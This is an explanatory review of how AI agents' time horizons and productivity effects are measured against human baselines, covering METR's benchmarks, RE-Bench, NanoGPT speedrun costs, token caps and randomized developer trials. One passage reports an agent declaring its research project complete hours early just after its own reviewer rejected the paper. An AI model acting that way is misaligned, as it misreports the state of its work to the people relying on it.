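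METR's formula gives a rough estimate of how much good notes could have helped the agents in the experiment. If notes turned an 87-minute issue into a 7-minute one, the predicted success rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would rise from about 28% to about 77%. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the notes contain everything a maintainer knows and that missing context caused all the extra failures. In practice, notes go out of date, and maintainers never write down some of what they know.

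An improvement of that size could determine whether the agent is worth using. A maintainer who needs 3.5 minutes to check the agent's work on a five-minute issue, and does the job by hand if the agent has failed, saves time only if the agent succeeds more than 70% of the time. For a contractor who needs 8 minutes to check the work and 81 to do the job, the threshold is about 10% (own calculations, excluding the time to write instructions). The same calculation is relevant to METR's study of experienced developers.

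Memory probably matters less to current agents' success on small issues. For an agent with a horizon of one working week, the formula predicts success on about 95% of 87-minute tasks and 99% of 7-minute ones (own calculation, with the same slope). Starting without memory then mostly requires extra computing. On work that depends on months of decisions, an agent without memory would still be at a disadvantage, unless it could learn the project as part of the task. METR suggested in 2025 that an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to do that, because new employees start to become useful after about a month.

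### SWE-bench Verified's engineer with a few hours in the code

SWE-bench Verified's time labels describe an engineer who is between the contractor and the maintainer in familiarity with the code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers experienced in Python screened 1,699 issues from 12 public repositories, and the benchmark contains 500 of those that passed. The labels are those developers' estimates of the time needed to decide on a solution and write it. They assume the engineer has already had a few hours to become familiar with the code, so they leave out most of the time a newcomer would spend learning it. They also assume the engineer finds the solution, though OpenAI expects that real engineers would sometimes fail.

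Most issues in SWE-bench Verified need only small fixes. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 39% are labeled "under 15 minutes", with fixes that change five lines of code on average. Another 52% are labeled "15 minutes to 1 hour", with fixes that change an average of 14 lines.

METR's contractors took 29 minutes longer than the labels on the smallest fixes and 12 minutes longer on fixes of one to four hours (own calculations). This again looks more like a fixed amount of added time than a multiple of the label. The added time is smaller than in METR's own repository, perhaps because the benchmark favours clearly written issues from well-known projects. But the evidence is just as limited. Brand and Denain point out that METR checked only about 1% of the benchmark and did not specify how well its engineers knew the repositories.

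Leaving a fixed amount of time out of every task's length shortens small tasks by the largest proportion, so it lowers the horizons of weak models far more than those of strong ones. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks but only 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. For o1, released 13 months later, the horizons are 39 and 51 minutes. Between the two models, the horizon doubles 2.2 times on METR's tasks, or once every 180 days, and 5.4 times on SWE-bench Verified, or once every 73 days (own calculations).

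The labels may not be the only cause of the faster doubling. Brand and Denain note that the repositories are popular and public, with nearly half the issues from the web framework Django, so models have probably seen much of the code in training. A model that has seen a repository's code is less of a newcomer to it than METR's contractors were. If later models had more of this exposure, that would also steepen the trend. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because the scores increasingly reflect exposure in training.

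Witkin expects better-qualified people to have the opposite effect on METR's own chart. Witkin argues that very short tasks can't get much shorter, but engineers with the right expertise might finish long ones much faster, and the doubling time would then be longer than METR reports. In the few measurements so far, knowing the code saved proportionally more time on the smaller jobs, contrary to what Witkin expects. But METR has not timed both a contractor and a maintainer on any job that took the maintainer more than 20 minutes. A lack of expertise could also slow people down proportionally more as tasks get longer, even if a lack of context does not. Witkin could still be right about tasks of many hours, where the newest models' horizons now lie.

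## Time limits: how the winner changes with the hours allowed

On tasks that take many hours, the result of a comparison also depends on how long each side may work. The best-known example is RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems from which METR took seven of its longest tasks. Agents won when both sides had two hours, and people won when both had 32 hours.

### RE-Bench at two, eight and 32 hours

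Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench in 2024. In each of its seven problems, participants start with a working but poor solution and try to improve it. One task is to make a program for a graphics processor run faster. Another is to repair a language model whose embeddings (the numbers that represent each word) are scrambled. A program scores every solution, with 0 for the starting point and 1 for a strong reference solution, so researchers can measure a participant's progress at any moment.

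Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, scoring above zero in 82% of them and matching or beating the reference solution in 24%. The agents ran on 2024 models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. With two hours in total per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. METR (2026) points to the same pattern in PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents and people reproduce research papers.

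Every human attempt in the study lasted eight hours, so the two-hour scores are what people had a quarter of the way through, and the 32-hour scores combine four attempts. In a review of ways to compare agents with people, METR (2026) notes that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, though it does not know how large the effect is. An expert with only two hours would probably have tried quick improvements first. The agents' fourfold lead may therefore come partly from comparing agents given two hours with people two hours into an eight-hour attempt.

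### What the best of four attempts measures

RE-Bench extends its time budgets with best-of-k, which means making k separate attempts and keeping the highest score. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if all attempts draw their scores from the same distribution, without ties, the best of n attempts beats the best of m others with probability n/(n + m), whatever the task. This is because each attempt is equally likely to score highest. For example, the best of four eight-hour attempts beats a fifth attempt 80% of the time (own calculation). On the Elo scale, used for chess ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so every tenfold increase in the number of attempts adds 400 points.

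None of that gain comes from learning. Suppose a person needs two hours to read the problem and set up. Four eight-hour attempts then leave 24 hours for work on the solution, while one 32-hour attempt leaves 30. The four people may also each hit the same dead ends, which one person would hit only once. But four people are more likely to include an exceptionally good one, so the combined score could be higher than a typical expert would reach in 32 hours.

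Liu and colleagues have evidence on which effect is larger, at least for very strong people. They collected the submissions of the top 50 finishers in seven programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. Each contest lasted 10 to 14 days and posed an optimisation puzzle with no known best answer. The contestants improved faster than best-of-k would predict, and later doublings of their time brought larger gains than earlier ones. In the one contest where agents and people had the same amount of time, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 levelled off within a day. The top ten contestants kept improving for days and overtook both.

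These contestants are an unusual reference human because Liu and colleagues chose them by final rank, which mostly excludes people who got stuck on the second day and never recovered. Each contestant's measured time also starts at their first submission, so it leaves out the initial reading but includes sleep. The result is good evidence that best-of-four understates what an outstanding person could do in a working week, but weaker evidence about RE-Bench's average expert.

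Agents can do better with several separate attempts than with one long one. On a puzzle about packing shapes, Liu and colleagues gave agents 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Splitting the tokens across three sessions beat a single long session by 264 Elo points, or a win rate of about 82% (own calculation). Ten short sessions did worse than three. On another problem, the results for one, two and three sessions were too close to tell apart. So an agent loses little by starting again, while a person loses what they have learned. Combining separate attempts probably suited RE-Bench's agents better than its people, yet the people still won by a factor of two at 32 hours.

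### Why agents gain early and people gain later

People start slowly because they have to read the problem, learn the code and set up experiments before they can improve anything. RE-Bench's agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. That explains the agents' early lead but not why they were behind at 32 hours, since they would still have been ahead if they had kept improving at the same rate.

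Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain the change of leader by supposing that some improvements are out of an agent's reach. Let λ be the share of possible improvements that the agent can find at all, x the effort spent, and r_A and r_H the rates at which the agent and the person find them. Working alone, they find these shares:

agent: λ(1 − e^(−r_A·x))

person: 1 − e^(−r_H·x)

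The agent rises quickly and stops at λ. The person rises slowly but can eventually find everything.

The model comes close to RE-Bench's results. Suppose the agent has found every improvement it can by two hours, and the person has found as many by eight hours and twice as many by 32. Then λ is about 46%, and the agent leads by 3.2 to 1 at two hours, a little less than the fourfold lead in RE-Bench. If the person also spends the first half hour only reading, the two-hour lead becomes 4 to 1 (own calculations). The match is only illustrative, because RE-Bench's scores don't measure the number of improvements and its 32 hours were not continuous. But a short setup delay matters much more under a tight time limit than under a generous one.

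Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that an agent in early 2026 contributes as much to a well-studied optimisation problem as a professional would in a week to a month. If the model is right, a second agent working on the same problem would add less than the first, because it would mostly find the same improvements.

Some agents level off simply because they stop trying. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research runs that each used less than half of the budget for model use. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automatic reviewer had rejected the paper again. In one run, the agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and never revised its approach after that, although it had 110 hours left.

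Better software around the model can change how much an agent gains from extra time. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) presents AiScientist, which starts more slowly than two rival agents, apparently because it first works on understanding the task and planning, but keeps improving after both have largely levelled off. When the researchers removed the shared files in which it keeps its working state, it still produced valid first solutions but won far fewer medals, the benchmark's mark of a top result. So part of the human advantage at long time limits comes from keeping track of earlier work, which agents can also do if their software lets them.

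METR's pass-or-fail data also offer weak evidence that people hold up better on long tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) starts from the idea that each extra minute of task length carries the same risk of failure. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant risk predicts about 6% at 12 hours, and they did better than that. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, even if people don't become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Suppose someone always succeeds at half of all tasks, and on the other half the chance of success halves with each hour of length. Overall success is then 75% at one hour, 63% at two and 56% at three (own calculation), so the decline slows even though the risk within each task never changes.

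### Equal cost instead of equal time

METR's 2026 comparison gives the agent and the person the same budget instead of the same amount of time. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person make equal progress. The agent is better value on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours for each further 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then ran agents built on six models, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including on experiments.

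GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR retested them. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, equal to about 22 hours of a contributor's time (own calculation). Some of its gains were too fragile to use. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of its speed-up, and about half of GPT-5.5's, was mergeable.

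These horizons depend heavily on what METR assumes about people:

| Assumed human cost of 1% more speed | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120 and GPT-5.5's by a factor of 59 (own calculations). A cheap enough person overtakes the agent before the agent's experiments have improved its results. In METR's time-horizon formula, people who take ten times as long raise every horizon by a factor of exactly ten.

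METR based its human benchmark partly on interviews with two contributors who hold 25 of the contest's 82 records, so its reference human already knows the contest well. One of them needed about 70 hours to set a first record, mostly to learn the code and the submission process. That time would cost $10,500 at $150 an hour (own calculation), so the agents would look much better compared with a newcomer. The same contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR doesn't count. Those hours add about 28 to each of the contributor's 18 records (own calculation), more than the average of 24 hours of direct work per record that the two reported. The $2,500 figure is therefore probably too low even for experts.

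The agents' costs matter less. Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of those costs, and METR thinks a more careful setup would be much cheaper but would hardly raise the final speed-up. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all. If so, a larger budget seldom turns an agent's loss into a win.

That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in the first half of 2026, but the point at which people overtake agents is moving. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best experts even though both sides had 120 wall-clock hours. An agent that leads at every budget has no expenditure horizon. METR's review suggests instead comparing what each side spends to reach the same score, which still works when the agent always wins.

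### Token limits as time limits

Agents have a time limit too, since researchers usually cap the number of tokens in each attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), likens a tight cap to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how such a cap affects time horizons in *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026. It found that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks from roughly two hours to 14, using the same human times in both measurements. That sevenfold change is larger than ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for differences between baseliners.

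The token cap also changes the trend across model releases. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that separate new models from old. For models released in the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. No model completed one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

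Even under the larger cap, a run costs far less than a person. AISI reports that runs with its 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost under $60. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, a 14-hour task costs $2,100 in human time, so the most expensive run cost less than 3% as much (own calculation). For these tasks, giving agents the same budget as the human would allow them far more compute than the usual limits do.

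More tokens do not help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. Models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts they were told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A person who answers each question once is not a fair match for a model that can resubmit until it is told its answer is right.

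A time horizon is therefore clearer when reported with its token budget. In one result, AISI gives the length of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would complete 80% of the time "with 2.5M tokens per task". METR checks after each set of runs whether the model had enough tokens, which should make its chart less sensitive to the budget.

### Work that takes people weeks

Where progress is easy to check, as in rebuilding an existing program or finding security flaws, agents already complete projects that would take experts days or weeks, according to METR (2026). But researchers have rarely timed people on work of that length. METR's January 2026 collection has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. The original collection had measured times for six of its 14 tasks of that length.

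Cost is again the main obstacle. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, or $480,000 at $150 an hour. If half the attempts failed, getting two successes per task would take about 6,400 hours and $960,000 (own calculations). By the time the specialists finished, the tasks might already be too easy for newer models.

Estimates are much cheaper, but they can miss most of the work in open-ended research. NanoGPT's contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which leave little trace in the final code. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each contribution from the code and the discussion around it. For one small change, the model estimated about seven hours and the contributor remembered 40. Over six contributions, the model's total was 37% too low. Memories are imperfect too, but someone who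 sees only the finished change can't count the failed attempts.

For very long projects, the time a human takes may be a poor measure of difficulty, even when it is accurately known. METR requires a task to be a connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. Cotra argues that most long software projects are closer to such a collection than they look. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month's work can be divided fairly well, and a project that takes years of labour should nearly always be divided.

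Cotra therefore discusses a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need. Suppose one person would need 20 weeks to build a shop's website, which consists of ten two-week parts, and also 20 weeks of continuous thought to complete a mathematical proof. Ten people might finish the website in three weeks, including time to coordinate, but they might not finish the proof any sooner. Team time probably reflects the difficulty for AI better than one person's time does, since many copies of an agent can also work in parallel.

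However, dividing the work also takes time. Cotra guesses that it could take two months to split a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole. Team time would also make the reference human harder to define, because the result would depend on the team's size, its manager and how well its members already knew the project. Paying several teams to build the same product would cost even more than paying individuals, so most team times would probably have to come from estimates or from companies' records of past projects. Those records describe people who already know their employer's code, unlike most of METR's baseliners.

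## METR's randomised study of developers working on their own projects

In early 2025, METR studied developers who knew their code far better than its contractors could. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who resolved 246 real issues in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each issue to allow or forbid AI use, and the developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

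### How the trial worked

METR found the developers through its own contacts and by writing to active contributors to popular repositories. Most had worked as software engineers for more than ten years, and on average they had made 1,500 commits (saved changes) to the project they worked on. The projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell programming language. The average repository was about ten years old, with 1.1 million lines of code and high standards for new contributions.

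Each developer listed issues they wanted to resolve anyway. METR asked them to split bigger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where they could. The developers then forecast how long each issue would take them with AI and without it. After the forecast, METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on that issue. Fixing the tasks in advance matters because AI can inflate other measures of output. A developer with AI might write longer code, or divide the same work into more pieces, without getting more done.

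On 136 issues the developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid for the subscriptions and gave each developer basic training in a half-hour call. On the other 110 issues the developers could search the web but not use generative AI.

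The developers recorded their own working time, excluding days spent waiting for a reviewer. The total covers work from reading the issue until the change was ready to merge, including corrections after review. They also recorded their screens for most of the work. On the issues with usable recordings, METR found a slowdown of 25% using recording lengths and 24% using the developers' reported times, so misreported times are unlikely to explain the result.

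METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Unlike its contract baseliners, they earned no bonus for speed, because a bonus could have tempted them to lower their standards or break issues into smaller ones.

The reference human in this trial is the same developer working without AI, who has full context and no time limit and must meet the project's usual standard. No developer did the same issue twice, so the trial compares averages over many issues.

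### The estimate

Issues vary a lot in size, which makes a simple comparison of averages noisy. METR therefore used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time an issue took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI. A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. ε is the unexplained variation, and METR estimates α, β and δ from the data. The effect of AI on working time is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17 (own calculation). The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

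The adjustment makes the slowdown smaller. Issues with AI took 34% longer in the raw averages, but the coin flips had put slightly harder issues in that group. The average forecast of the time needed without AI was 116 minutes for those issues and 106 for the others. Dividing the raw ratio of 1.34 by the ratio of the forecasts gives a slowdown of about 22%, close to the regression's figure (own calculation).

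### What developers and outside experts expected

METR collected forecasts from the developers and from two groups of outside experts. The experts had detailed information about the trial, including the repositories and how much the developers had used AI tools, and METR offered them money for accurate forecasts.

| Estimate | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economists | 39% shorter |
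| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers, before each issue | 24% shorter |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) |

For an issue that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought afterwards that they had spent about 80 minutes with AI. The measured equivalent is 119 minutes, about one and a half times their estimate (own calculations).

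The developers' forecasts of how long issues would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They overestimated how much AI would help overall, but they had some idea of where it would help most. On issues where they expected it to cut the time by a third or more, it did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell.

In an article on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) says the evidence for this gap is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. One end of the confidence interval is close to no effect, but even that end is far from a 20% saving. METR also expects the gap to carry over to other settings better than the 19% figure. It considered leading with the gap for these reasons, but decided that this would play down a slowdown it had measured.

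The gap also helps to explain how a slowdown was possible. The developers were free to ignore AI, so they could have stopped using it if they had noticed it was slowing them down. Some may have accepted slower work because it was easier. Several said that AI made issues less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

### Familiarity, size and quality standards

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. The five likely causes are excessive optimism, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of the repositories, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge of the code.

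For the second half of the issues, the developers rated how much experience they had with that type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on familiar types of task and on those they could do from memory. One developer, who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change), guessed that AI had saved three hours on the job. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence, and warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subsets of issues.

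Those ratings measure skill more than context, because they compare more and less familiar types of task within a project that the developer knew well. None of the participants was like the contractor in the invented repair, who was equally skilled but new to the code. The paper's argument that context reduces the benefit of AI therefore depends partly on what developers said and partly on comparison with earlier trials whose participants knew less about the code.

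The evidence on repository size is also indirect, because METR did not test the same developers on small projects. The developers reported that AI did worse in large, complicated code, where it sometimes changed unrelated files and they had to find and undo the damage.

When a project has high standards, somebody has to spend time bringing mediocre AI output up to them. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the recordings, they spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed issues reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. That is about 15 minutes on an issue that takes 119 minutes (own calculation), not counting the time spent writing instructions. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information,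 but this did not save enough time to offset the extra work and waiting.

The AI lacked some knowledge that the developers had never put into words. One developer compared it to a new contributor who doesn't pick the right place to make a change. Another knew that an odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it, and found such details very hard to explain to a model. METR's contractors had a similar problem when they worked on METR's own repository.

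Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, has maintained jsdom since 2012. The project reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has about a million lines of code. Denicola had Cursor's agent write a large batch of similar tests. Although the neighbouring folders held many examples to copy, the agent left out the links to the bug reports, tested things that nobody had reported and added needless comments. After Denicola improved the instructions, it produced three or four good tests in a row, then went wrong again and needed a fresh session. The job took 4 hours 20 minutes, against a forecast of one hour. Denicola enjoyed it more than writing near-identical tests by hand, but doesn't think it was faster. The case shows how a developer can spend hours correcting an agent that keeps getting the work nearly right. It is weak evidence that AI slowed the work, since Denicola also misjudged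 issues done without AI: one took 6 minutes instead of 20, and another 90 instead of 60.

The most important explanation that METR could not rule out is that developers did more work on an issue when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast time, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). If the extra code was useful, the 19% slowdown overstates the loss in productivity. But developers who said that AI had made their issues grow slowed down less than the rest, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

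The developers also chose the order of their work, so they could have done the no-AI issues when they were fresh, though none reported doing this. Several said that being in an experiment had led them to use AI where it didn't help. The issues were smaller than their usual work, which could have favoured working either with or without AI, because small, clear jobs suit AI but an expert can also finish them quickly alone.

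METR found little sign of several more mundane problems. Developers used AI against the rules in 3 of 54 recordings. Those who worked in similar editors with and without AI had a slowdown of 24%, so an unfamiliar editor is not the cause. Developers who completed every assigned issue had a slowdown of 21%.

### Two earlier trials with different people

Earlier trials had found that AI made programmers faster. In the best known, run in 2022 and reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelancers through the website Upwork. Most were aged 25 to 34 and lived in India or Pakistan, and they had six years of coding experience on average. They all had to write a toy web server in JavaScript, starting from a short template, and could see the 12 automatic tests their program had to pass. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half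 an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Forty-five of the participants, chosen at random, were given GitHub Copilot, an early AI assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Like METR's time horizons, these averages leave out people who did not finish, here about a quarter of the participants (own calculation). Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

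The freelancers, by contrast, underestimated the effect of AI. They estimated a gain of 35%, well below the measured gain. So people's estimates of their own uplift can be far too high or far too low, and there is no standard correction for them.

No one, including the freelancers, had context on the project, because it did not exist before the experiment. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied developers more like METR's. These 4,867 developers were doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, the companies randomly chose which developers could use Copilot first, and Cui and colleagues then counted pull requests.

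Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those invited had signed up after two weeks, and about 43% after two reminders several months later. Cui and colleagues therefore used the random invitation to estimate the effect on developers who took up Copilot because they were invited. Comparing users with non-users would have lost the benefit of random assignment, and comparing everyone invited with everyone else would have mixed users with many non-users. They gave more weight to weeks in which the invited and uninvited groups differed most in their use of Copilot. They found 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46% (own calculation).

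The three companies' separate estimates were 27%, 18% and 54%, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture had abandoned an earlier experiment after mass layoffs. The incomplete data from that experiment give an estimate of 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points, and including them would lower the overall gain to 21%.

For Microsoft, Cui and colleagues could also divide developers by tenure and level. The table gives the effect on pull requests, first with the extra weight on the most informative weeks, then with all weeks weighted equally.

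| Microsoft developers | Weighted (main method) | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter time at the company | +39% | +31% |
| Longer time at the company | +13% | −18% |
| Junior | +40% | +26% |
| Senior | +7% | −20% |

Newer and more junior staff gained more by either method. The gaps between the groups are statistically significant only in the unweighted results, and those tests show that the groups differ but do not establish that Copilot reduced the output of senior staff. Cui and colleagues prefer the weighted figures because they are more precise. They add that more of the long-serving developers stopped using Copilot after trying it, which would move that group's estimate towards zero.

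### How much the people explain

The results of the three trials fall in the order we would expect from how much context the participants had. People with no context gained the most from AI, company staff gained less, and developers with years of experience on one project lost time.

| | Peng and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Freelancers | Company developers | Experienced open-source developers |
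| Context | None, as the project was new | Their employer's software | Five years on the project on average |
| Work | One toy web server | Ordinary work | Issues they had chosen themselves |
| AI | Copilot, 2022 | Copilot, 2022–23 | Mostly Cursor with Claude, 2025 |
| Measure | Time until 12 tests pass | Pull requests per week | Time until the change is mergeable |
| Incentive | More pay for speed | Ordinary employment | $150 an hour |
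| Result with AI | 56% less time | 26% more pull requests | 19% more time |

In tasks per hour, the first result means people worked 2.3 times as fast with AI, and the last means they worked 0.84 times as fast (own calculations). The middle result can't be converted so simply, because developers also spend time in meetings, on reviews and on planning.

The results within each trial also hint at the same pattern. Less experienced freelancers and junior staff at Microsoft gained more, and METR's developers lost less time on unfamiliar kinds of work. The evidence from each trial is weak, but it is consistent across different tasks and tools.

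But the tasks differed as well as the people. The toy server suited a language model well because it was short and probably resembled a lot of code in the model's training data. The freelancers' code only had to pass 12 visible tests, while METR's developers had to satisfy reviewers who also cared about style, documentation and how a change fitted into the rest of the project. If the freelancers had needed to meet that standard, they would have spent some of the time they saved on checking and corrections.

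Becker and colleagues point out that Cui and colleagues' measure could exaggerate the gain, because developers with AI might split the same work into more pull requests. Cui and colleagues expect the size of a pull request to stay fairly stable within a company. They also found that reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, which is some evidence against a fall in quality, but the share of successful builds fell at Accenture.

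The form of the tool may also matter. Copilot in 2022 mostly completed code that a programmer was already writing, so a bad suggestion took only a moment to dismiss. METR's developers also used automatic completion on the great majority of AI-allowed issues, but they could lose more time when an agent took on a whole issue and failed. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before undoing everything and starting again by hand.

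The difference in models can't explain why METR's trial found a slowdown when the Copilot trial found a speedup. METR's trial used much stronger models than the one behind Copilot in 2022, which should have improved the result.

Independence may also be a factor. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, counts METR's trial as the first independent randomised trial among the studies it covers. Both earlier papers have authors at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot. Random assignment limits how far this could distort the results, but a company still chooses what to test and measure.

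Cui and colleagues' trial is the strongest reason to doubt that differences between participants fully explain the trials' different results. Becker and colleagues class its participants as experienced developers who know their code well, yet these developers still gained from AI on average. The best test, which none of the three trials ran, would be to give the same issues to maintainers and to equally skilled newcomers, with and without AI, and hold both groups to the same standard.

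### Objections and METR's replies

The sample of sixteen developers is very small, and five of them did 112 of the 246 issues (46%), while one did only two (own calculations from the paper's list of participants). About three quarters were slower with AI, and the rest were faster or unaffected. METR checked whether the result depended on its statistical method. Adjusting for differences between developers gave similar estimates, but resampling developers as well as issues gave a somewhat wider confidence interval. The published interval starts at only 2%, so a slightly wider one could include zero.

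METR also did not pick the developers at random from all maintainers. The interval therefore shows how precisely METR measured the effect on these 16 people, but gives little indication of how much the effect would differ for another 16. METR does not claim that its participants represent most software developers, and says its results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

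Recruitment may have skewed the sample further, because people who rely heavily on AI have good reason to refuse a study that bars them from using it for half their work. No one raised this with METR during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would be unlikely to take part again for that reason.

Others objected that the models were already out of date. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4. METR replied that the developers mostly used the best models then available, and that it had never claimed later ones would have the same effect. It had said in the original paper that more reliable or faster AI could speed up these same developers. Its follow-up study weakly suggests that this had probably happened by early 2026.

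The most widely discussed objection concerns how much practice the developers had. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argued that AI tools take much longer to learn than people expect, and that the developers in the trial were still learning them. He noted that 56% of them had never used Cursor before. The only developer known at the time to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor worked faster with AI.

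That last piece of evidence weakened soon after METR published the paper, when a second developer corrected their survey answer to say they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer was slower with AI. With both developers included, the estimated time saving for people with over 50 hours of practice falls from about 25% to roughly zero. METR also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed issues made little difference.

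Willison reprints further replies from Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker. Before the trial, more than 90% of the developers had used language models, and most outside reviewers had thought that prompting skill was what mattered. Participants in some earlier trials got faster with no more practice with their tools than METR's developers had. Peng and colleagues' freelancers, for example, learned about Copilot from a one-minute video. Lack of practice therefore can't easily explain why METR's result differs from theirs, although Cursor's agent may take more skill to use well than autocomplete does. Rush agrees that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours of use, which the trial could not test.

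Rush also points out that more practice with AI would change the reference human. Developers who have used AI for a long time may get worse at working without it. A trial with such developers could find a large uplift partly because they had become slower without AI, even if they were no faster with it than METR's developers.

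## Why time horizons and the developer study point in different directions

In early 2025, METR's two best-known results seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning it could complete roughly half of the hour-long tasks in METR's collection without help. In the same months, the developers in METR's randomised study took 19% longer to complete issues in their own projects when they were allowed to use AI. According to Becker and colleagues, recordings show that these developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than any other model. The issues took two hours on average, and many took about one. It is odd that a model able to do an hour's work alone would slow down developers who were free not to use it.

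The two results can both be true. By METR's formula, a model with a one-hour horizon completes only about 35% of two-hour tasks (own calculation). AI could also have saved time on many issues in the trial despite the average slowdown. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-analysed the trial's public data and found that AI could have saved time on between 3% and 82% of the issues. The range is so wide because no developer did the same issue both with and without AI. AI may have shortened most issues a little and lengthened some a lot, but that doesn't explain why the losses outweighed the savings.

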